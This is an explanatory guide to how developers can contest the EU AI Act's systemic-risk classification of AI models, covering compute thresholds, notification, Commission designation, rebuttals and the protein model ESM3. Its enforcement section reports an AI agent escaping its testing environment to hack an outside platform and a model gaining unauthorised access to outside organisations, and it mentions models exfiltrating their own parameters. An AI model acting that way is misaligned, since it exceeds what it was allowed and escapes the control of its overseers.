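# Contesting capability-based designations of AI models

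## What it means to classify an AI model by its capabilities

A capability-based designation is a regulator's decision to place an AI model in a stricter legal class because tests show it to be among the most capable. The model is the trained core of a product such as a chatbot. A designated model's developer must do more testing, reporting and security work, which gives it a reason to dispute the decision and the regulator a reason to make sure the decision can withstand a challenge. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets out a procedure for such disputes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce the Act against developers of the most capable models.

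### Measuring capability

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored as a percentage. Anyone can rerun it and use it to compare models, but it reveals little about work that has no answer key. To evaluate that kind of work, evaluators compare the model with people. Specialists either attempt the same task or grade the model's work beside a colleague's without knowing which is which. In an agent task, evaluators give the model a goal, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and time to work, then check whether it reached the goal. For example, they might ask it to break into a test server they deliberately left vulnerable.

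These results all depend on how the model was tested as well as on the model itself. The same model may fail a task when given a one-line prompt but pass it with better instructions, a code interpreter and fifty attempts. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for this prompting, tooling and effort, and two honest teams can get different scores because one did more of it.

Legislators can use a simpler measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before a big training run starts, because training takes a large up-front allocation of computing power, as the European Commission points out in its answers to common questions about the Act. A test score is available only once there is a model to test. Compute is also easier to agree on, since two people with the same training records should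 arrive at roughly the same figure.

Compute is a proxy for what worries legislators, which is what a model can do or help someone else do. Capability depends only loosely on the number of operations used to produce a model, since better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Under the Commission's counting rules, a provider must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data (such as text written by another model) if the data are not publicly accessible, but it need not count the compute used to train the other model. A small model can therefore be trained on the output of a much larger one and stay under a compute limit that the larger one exceeds.

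The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), had a pool of outside experts work on this problem from September 2024 to June 2025. One of their six reports covers compute thresholds, and another proposes a framework for categorising general-purpose models. The Act uses capability as the legal criterion and compute as a proxy for it.

### The AI Act's scheme

The Act's strictest rules for models apply only to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many applications (Article 3(63)). A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it performs only one task. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) and it can generate language or turn text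 into images or video. A narrow model trained with more computation than this may still fall outside the definition, and a versatile model trained with less may fall within it.

Within that group, the Act singles out models with high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)). Because the legal test is a comparison with models that keep improving, its outcome can change even if the model being classified does not. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledged that membership of the class may change with the state of the art. It counted only a handful of companies with models in the class at the time.

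The class is named after systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties this risk to high-impact capabilities and requires a significant impact on the EU market, either from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear incidents, loss of human control over models, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

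A model can enter the class under Article 51 in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on the seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include benchmark results and number of users. For anyone planning a challenge, it matters that "classification" covers entry by either route, while "designation" covers only entry by an individual Commission decision.

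Here the shortcut comes in. Under the compute presumption, a model whose training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. That is ten trillion trillion operations. A common approximation allows six operations for every parameter (adjustable number) in the model and every token (word fragment) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

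By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion training tokens. The Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, estimated in its 2024 answers that such a run costs tens of millions of euros. Providers may calculate training compute either from the model's architecture, as this formula does, or from the hardware used.

The threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, but the class is meant to capture models that compare with the best available. As the best models improve, more and more models will cross the threshold without coming close to them in capability. Providers of these models will have the strongest case for a rebuttal, the argument that a model should stay out of the class although it meets the condition. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) when necessary to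 keep up with the state of the art. Until it does, providers have to use rebuttals to keep such models out of the class one at a time.

The Commission treats every version that the same provider derives from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a release under a new name may not legally be a new model. It also generally disregards safety measures when deciding whether a model belongs in the class. In the Commission's view, training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces a risk without removing the capability that creates the risk.

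### What follows from being in the class

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must produce some paperwork under Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk.

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
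- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay.
- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against intrusion, theft and leaks.

The Commission reads "serious incident" broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the exfiltration of a model's parameters, even by the model itself. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, or can argue that some other means is adequate. Open-source developers lose more than others when their models enter the class, because all their exemptions from the Article 53 paperwork stop applying.

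A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so this grace period can cover a product released today.

### The provider, the regulator and the courts

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It can be based anywhere in the world. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes a third as much compute as training the original model did.

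The AI Office, a department of the Commission, applies these rules. It has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so a provider does not face 27 national regulators on this question. Agence Europe reported in June 2026, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, that about 40 of the Office's staff work on AI safety. With so few, the Office will probably rely on providers' own test results and on outside experts.

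The main outside experts are the members of the scientific panel, whose appointment the Commission announced on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The 60 members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than three nationals of any one country. They advise on classification and evaluation methods, and can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that can lead to a model's designation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as a member. The AI Office has also appointed him as its Lead Scientific Adviser, with model testing and evaluation among his subjects.

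The EU courts in Luxembourg are above them all. The General Court hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. The Commission has published guidelines on how it understands the Act and bases its enforcement on them, but they are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that thinks the guidelines misread the Act can therefore argue this in court.

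The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the point. Suppose a landlord wants to keep a deposit because of a cracked sink, and nobody can establish whether the crack was there when the tenant moved in. If the landlord bears the burden, the tenant gets the money back. The compute presumption places the burden on the provider, so the provider loses if the evidence about the model's capabilities is inconclusive.

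The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be for the side that bears the burden of proof to succeed. Crumbs on a child's sleeve are enough for a parent to conclude who ate the cake, but an employer needs stronger evidence to dismiss a cashier for theft.

The standard of review applies only once a court is involved, and concerns how closely the judges re-examine the regulator's decision. A student who appeals against an exam mark may face a board that marks the whole paper again, or one that only checks whether the examiner added up the points correctly and followed the published criteria. The student's chances are much better before the first board if the examiner judged the answers poorly but added the points correctly.

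### Enforcement as of December 2026

For the first year after the duties took effect in August 2025, the AI Office could talk to providers but not compel them. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission still describes as the Office's "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026, it can also demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risk. In serious cases, it can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

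The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties, so the Office must already have some working view of which providers belong in that class. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded reporters that recalling a model was possible "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this remark as the first public mention of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

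Those incidents had happened during tests over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Also on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in Dublin that the Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, but she did not name any company. On 24 November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act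 Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as asking questions.

The dispute over these cases is about the Act's scope, not the models' capabilities. Lawyers quoted in the October coverage argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The text gives them some support, since the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission also holds that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, at least if that use is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The case for exemption looks weakest when the model was already on the market when the test went wrong. No EU court has ruled on the question.

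Outsiders have little information about which models are in the class. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the first version. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list. Searches in early December 2026 found no official list elsewhere, no public designation decision and no public ruling on a rebuttal, though they may have missed something on the Commission's website. A lack of designations would not be surprising, since a model above the compute threshold enters the class without one. The lack of published rebuttal rulings is a bigger problem for providers, who have no example of an argument that the Commission has accepted or refused.

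## Which route led to the classification

A model can enter the systemic-risk class without a Commission decision, so a provider that wants to object must first establish how its model entered it. The route determines which objections the provider can raise, when its extra duties began and whether it can later ask the Commission to reassess the model.

Usually the provider starts the process. Article 52(1) requires it to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If the provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model under the same paragraph. If the provider had nothing to notify, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(4) on the basis of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

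| Route | Trigger | Who moves first | Start of duties | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, Article 52(1) | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities | The provider, within two weeks | When the model meets the condition | Rebuttal filed with the notification, then court |
| Designation of an un-notified model, Article 52(1) | The model met the same condition and the provider stayed silent | The Commission | When the model met the condition, which may be long before the decision | Comments before the decision, then court; Article 52 provides neither a rebuttal nor a reassessment |
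| Designation on the Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision | Comments before the decision, then court; a reassessment request after six months |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give different starting dates for a provider's Article 55 duties depending on the route to classification, and the dates can be months apart. Suppose a training run passes 10^25 operations on 1 March and the Commission sends a designation decision on 1 September. The duties begin on 1 September if the decision rests on Annex XIII, but on 1 March if it rests on a failure to notify. In the second case, the provider may already have been in breach for six months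 when it receives the decision.

### Notification by the provider

The two-week notification period starts on the day the model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. The European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before they start a large training run. A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations must therefore notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout development.

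The notification itself can be short. It has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25) and describe how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. The rebuttal is harder, because Article 52(2) lets the provider present its arguments "with its notification", so the same two-week limit applies. A provider that expects to cross the threshold should therefore start preparing its case against classification while it is still planning the run.

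If the European Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model leaves the class, but the Commission reserves the right to designate it later under Annex XIII. For example, a provider could show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission could still designate it a year later because of how many users it has.

### Why a benchmark score does not trigger notification

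Article 52(1) does not mention compute. Read literally, it would require a developer to notify the European Commission of a model trained with only 5 × 10^24 operations if the model matched the leading models on benchmarks. The Commission reads it more narrowly. Until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, it requires notification only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a developer modifies a model with high-impact capabilities on a large enough scale.

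This reading makes practical sense. A two-week deadline needs a starting date, and a provider can't tell on which day its model acquired "high-impact capabilities" if nobody has named the benchmark or the pass mark. The legislators expected such marks to be set later. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, benchmarks and indicators should supplement the compute threshold and be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk.

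The Commission has been slow to supply them. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans for the compute threshold, which France and Germany wanted to raise to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026 an internal Commission note set priorities for the year's secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the note kept the review of the compute threshold as a priority but put the systemic-risk criteria on a "de-prioritised" list. These criteria are probably the ones in Annex XIII, new capability benchmarks, or both. It was unclear whether items on that list could still go ahead in 2026.

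Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed even to a new compute figure, although tens of models looked likely to pass the existing one within months. The text of *Article 51* as of 27 July 2026 still sets the presumption at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on either point since then.

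For now, test scores enter a classification dispute mainly when a provider offers low scores in a rebuttal or the Commission relies on high ones in an Annex XIII designation.

The guidelines also state that a model belongs to the class from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. A model that scores at the top but was trained with less than 10^25 operations could therefore already be in the class, although its provider had nothing to notify. A provider that relied on the Commission's published reading would have a good defence against a fine for not notifying, but it is less clear that it would cover a failure to carry out the Article 55 duties. The Commission could avoid the problem by designating the model under Annex XIII, which would give the duties a definite starting date.

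### Designation of a model the Commission was not told about

The final sentence of Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model "presenting systemic risks" that it has not been notified about. The guidelines tie this power to a provider's failure to notify the Commission of a model that met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is a breach. The Commission can also fine the provider for that failure.

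Most disputes on this route will probably be about how training compute was calculated. The Commission has to show that the cumulative total passed 10^25 operations. The provider may argue that the Commission overestimated how long the provider's hardware ran, or added together the compute of two models that came from separate pre-training runs. A provider can also pass the threshold without noticing, because all its later training of the same model counts towards the total. For example, a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to pre-train will pass the threshold after a further 1.1 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning.

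A provider that did not notify the Commission has fewer ways to object than providers on the other routes. Under Article 52(2), a provider submits its rebuttal with its notification. Article 52(5) offers reassessment only to providers whose models were designated "pursuant to paragraph 4", which covers designations based on the Annex XIII criteria. The provider could send a late notification with arguments, but Article 52 does not say whether the Commission would have to consider them. It can also comment before the Commission decides and go to court afterwards.

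This puts providers at risk if they honestly believe their model is not general-purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations. Its compute and text output meet the rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, but it falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well. A developer of a much larger specialised model might reason the same way and not notify the Commission. If the Commission disagreed, the developer would face backdated duties and a possible fine, and would have lost its chance to file a rebuttal. Notifying while expressly disputing that the model is general-purpose looks safer. The Act has no special procedure for this, but Article 52 does not rule it out.

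When a model is over the compute threshold and its provider has not notified the Commission, the Commission can in principle choose between the two kinds of designation. It has little reason to choose Annex XIII, because a compute figure is easier to prove than equivalence under seven criteria, and under a compute-based designation the duties date from the moment the model met the condition. The provider's interests are the opposite, so it has reason to check which paragraph the decision cites and whether the stated reasons fit that paragraph.

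### Designation on the Annex XIII criteria

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can bring a general-purpose model into the class if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens;
- (c) the compute used for training, or a substitute such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption;
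- (d) the kinds of input and output, including the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and specific types such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it;
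- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Only criterion (e) rests directly on evaluation evidence. Criterion (d) rests on it partly, because comparing a model with a capability threshold for its type of output requires testing the model. The Commission has not yet set such thresholds by delegated act. The first three criteria depend on training records, and the last two on customer records. The Commission may amend the list of criteria by delegated act.

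The Act does not weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". A provider that discredits the Commission's benchmark results may therefore still lose on the remaining evidence. The Commission would have a weak case if it had little evidence beyond one high score.

The wording "capabilities or an impact" suggests that the European Commission could designate a mediocre model merely because many people use it. Recital 111 also mentions significant impact on the market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's answers to common questions include "other models that have an equivalent impact" alongside the most advanced ones. The provider's best reply would be that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot present a systemic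 risk, however popular it is. The Commission has the stronger argument on the text of Article 51, since the provider's reading would leave the words "or an impact" with almost no effect. But a decision based on reach alone would be risky to defend, and a careful Commission would add at least some evidence of capability.

### How the scientific panel issues a qualified alert

Article 90, the provision on alerts, has applied only since 2 August 2026. The panel is ready to use it. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

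Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. This low threshold makes sense for a warning, but it means that an alert proves little by itself.

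The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 of 60, however many vote. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, where members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. Those rules must be public, so a provider can check whether the panel followed them. The panel sends the alert and its supporting evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface.

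Getting evidence from the provider is harder, because the panel can't demand documents. A rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) agree. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the provider's trade secrets, normally within two weeks. If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors see the material, for a limited time. Because only an appointed rapporteur has this power, members who start an alert on their own may have to build it from public information and their own tests. A provider that receives such an alert can check whether the panel guessed at any facts that the provider's records can correct.

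The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or require measures. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. It can first ask the panel for more information, in which case the two weeks start when that information arrives. Designation is not one of these powers, so an alert will probably lead to an investigation before a designation, and the evidence in the final decision may be quite different from the evidence in the alert. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page also describes investigations as the typical follow-up.

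Article 52(4) of the Act allows the Commission to designate a model following an alert under Article 90(1)(a), which concerns a concrete risk. It does not mention alerts under point (b), which concern a suspicion that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, although these bear most directly on classification. A provider might argue that a designation following a point (b) alert has no legal basis. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Commission can also designate on its own initiative and could adopt the panel's evidence as its own. For the same reason, a flaw in the panel's vote may not invalidate a designation whose reasons can stand without the alert.

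Bias could be a more substantial objection. Panel members must not work for a provider of AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. When the AI Office acts on an alert, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel also advise it on the measures. An undeclared interest of one of those three could taint the Commission's work as well as the panel's alert.

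### Whether systemic risk needs separate proof

The Act defines high-impact capabilities and systemic risk separately, and lawyers disagree about whether a model needs both to belong in the class. Under the one-element reading, a model only has to match the most advanced models, while the two-element reading also requires it to present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

The wording of *Article 51* suggests that high-impact capabilities are enough for classification. A model "shall be classified" if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them. Recital 111 supports this reading, stating that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". On this view, the legislators had already decided that the most capable models present systemic risks, so nobody has to prove it for each one.

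In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that classification requires two elements. In their view, a model must have high-impact capabilities and must also pose a systemic risk that is significant, specific to those capabilities and able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. They point out that the one-element reading would put every leading model in the class, even one that presented no systemic risk because, for example, its safeguards were near-perfect.

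Article 52(2) supports this view. It lets a provider show that, because of its specific characteristics, its model does not present systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement of high-impact capabilities in Article 51(1)(a). If having these capabilities always settled the question, the provider of a model that actually has them could never use this exception. The European Commission accepts that such cases may exist, but it disregards mitigations, whether in place or planned, and so excludes the example that Hacker and colleagues use. The provider would have to rely on some other feature of the model, for example by showing that other companies cannot build on it and that harm therefore cannot spread through their products.

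No EU court has decided how to reconcile these provisions. The most convincing way is to treat capability as the condition for entering the class and absence of systemic risk as an exception that the provider has to raise. This gives effect to the word "any" in Article 51 and keeps Article 52(2) from being redundant. The Commission would also not have to prove a separate risk every time a provider notifies.

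If a court did require proof of risk, the parties would next argue about what makes a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue that a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, need not be unique to the most advanced models, since older models present most of the same categories. They would welcome a broader interpretation that covers any risk from capabilities found in the most advanced models, including ordinary text generation, but conclude that it doesn't fit the Act. Under the interpretation they think prevails, a risk is specific if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

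That would turn a legal question into one that evaluators can test. If the Commission is worried about biological weapons, for example, evaluators could measure how much the contested model helps people with relevant tasks and compare this with the help they get from an older, widely available model. If the difference is negligible, the provider has an argument against the classification, even if both models are dangerous. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for this, because a serious risk can drop out of the definition merely by becoming common.

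The dispute matters for Annex XIII designations too. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model "as presenting systemic risks" on the basis of seven criteria, none of which directly measures harm. A provider could argue that parameter counts and user numbers do not establish a risk. The Commission can easily protect itself by naming the risk in its decision and explaining how it depends on the model's capabilities and how it could spread, so that the decision could stand on either reading.

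### A test case: the protein model ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues for designating ESM3, a family of protein-design models, under Annex XIII. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model fills in what is missing. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger two only through an online service with safety filters.

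Qureshi and colleagues start their argument from risk. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. Other researchers they cite doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk. A court would probably want firmer evidence.

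The model's training compute is too low for the notification route. The paper reports 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a ninth of the threshold, and attributes this figure to the smallest version, though it probably belongs to the largest. At six operations per parameter and token, 1.4 billion parameters and the stated 771 billion tokens come to about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. That is about 1/165 of the reported figure and well below even the Commission's 10^23 rule of thumb for general-purpose models. If the Commission copied such a figure into a decision, the provider could use this simple calculation to discredit it.

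Some of the Annex XIII criteria support designating ESM3, and others count against it. Criterion (d) supports designation most strongly because it names biological sequences as an example. Under criterion (e), Qureshi and colleagues can cite peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. But the test in the Act is whether its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and there is no agreed way to compare a protein-design score with results in programming or mathematics. ESM3 also returns a protein rather than carrying out tasks by itself, so it would score low on autonomy. Its parameters and compute count against designation, particularly for the open version. The paper gives no figures for business users or registered end-users, and people who download a model need not register with its developer.

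The Commission would first have to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because Article 51 applies only to such models. There is a reasonable case that it is. Recital 98 treats models as displaying significant generality if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data). ESM3 fits that description. It can also generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given structure and annotate functions. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that these could count as a wide range of distinct tasks, even though they all concern proteins. They also take the Act's reference to biological sequences as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind.

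The case against classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model is stronger than the case for it. The Commission's rule of thumb requires a model to generate language or turn text into images or video, and ESM3 does neither. The Commission also lists models trained specifically to model physical systems as outside the definition if they do only a narrow set of tasks well. The Act's reference to biological sequences doesn't settle the matter, because it could still apply to general-purpose language models that read and write them, even if protein models fall outside the Act. Under the guidelines, a model that doesn't meet the rule of thumb can still qualify if it is versatile, but the Commission would be using this exception for the first time, and for a model that resembles its own examples of excluded models.

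Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well. The order matters if the provider is likely to sue, because if the Commission designated ESM3 first, the provider could quote the current guidelines against it. The Commission can revise the guidelines on its own, for example by recognising models that perform many distinct tasks within one scientific field. If it did so before designating ESM3, it would still have to defend the new interpretation in court, but it would no longer be contradicting its own guidelines. Legislators could go further and amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose.

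## Filing arguments against classification with the notification

A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can contest the classification in the same filing that reports the crossing. Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets the provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". If the arguments are insufficient, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them. The Act does not explain what makes an argument sufficient, so providers have to work from paragraphs 30 to 42 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

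Industry had little chance to comment on those paragraphs. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with the draft that the Commission released for consultation that spring. The draft did not cover notification in detail, and most of the procedure for contesting a classification first appeared in the final text.

The guidelines appear to be unchanged since then. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) has only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes, because the content it describes is that of the 2025 version, including the 10^23 rule of thumb. An unannounced replacement in the autumn of 2026 would be easy to miss, so a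 provider should check the Commission's site on the day it files. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when practical experience, market developments or a ruling by the Court of Justice makes this necessary, and that it may amend or withdraw them.

### Estimating the compute

Before the main training run, a provider can estimate its compute from the hardware instead of from parameters and tokens:

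training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 61 days if they ran at 40% of their peak.

The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 non-public synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it builds on existing model weights, it must add the compute that went into them. It can leave out testing, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a provider can't lower its figure by switching to less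 precise arithmetic.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25, the true figure could be between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25, which is all above the threshold. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 is below the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission expects a notification once the provider can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is reasonably likely. A provider with an estimate just below the threshold should therefore write down why it expects to stay below it.

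Overestimating compute is also a problem, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold when it assesses a rebuttal. A provider that assumes its chips run at 60% of their peak when they run at 40% reports 50% more compute than it uses, which makes its model look closer to the leading models than it is.

### The two weeks and the filing

The notification period can start before training does, as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. In a dispute about lateness, the Commission will probably look for the day the provider committed itself, for example in a board decision or a contract for computing time. The provider must notify "without delay", and two weeks is only the outer limit.

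According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, early notice is particularly important for open-source models because developers may find it harder to take the measures the Act requires after they release the parameters. The AI Office will therefore probably care more than usual about when a provider files if that provider plans an open release.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit the documents through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform. An authorised representative can file for a provider based outside the EU.

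Providers have only two weeks to prepare a rebuttal, but the deadline is less strict than the text of Article 52(2) suggests. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that it may consider new information submitted after the notification, once that information becomes available, because the provider has a right to good administration. The guidelines contain no such statement. This allowance is for new information, so it may not help a provider that files no arguments with the notification and sends its first ones a month later. It is safer to include every argument in the original filing, even briefly, and to list what evidence will follow and when.

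A provider can also talk to the AI Office before it files. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects its technical dialogues with companies to continue and intensify after August 2026. The guidelines don't specify which benchmarks the Office wants to see, and such a conversation could settle that.

### What the rebuttal should contain

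Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that argues its model is not capable enough for the class "should" include whatever it knows at the time about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also "strongly" advises adding anything else that bears on capability. The left-hand column below lists its examples. The guidelines do not explain why these examples matter, but the likely reasons are easy to infer.

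| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters and training examples | Shows whether the compute went into a very large model or into long training of a smaller one |
| Architecture | Shows, for example, whether the model uses all its parameters for each token or only some of them |
| Data curation and processing | Shows whether the model learned from material on programming, biology or other sensitive subjects |
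| Training techniques | Reinforcement learning on hard problems can add reasoning ability that a pre-training forecast misses |
| Input and output modalities | Limits the kinds of task the model can attempt |
| Expected tool use | A model with a code interpreter or web browser can do things it can't do alone |
| Expected context length | Limits how much material the model can work on at once, and so how long a task it can carry through |

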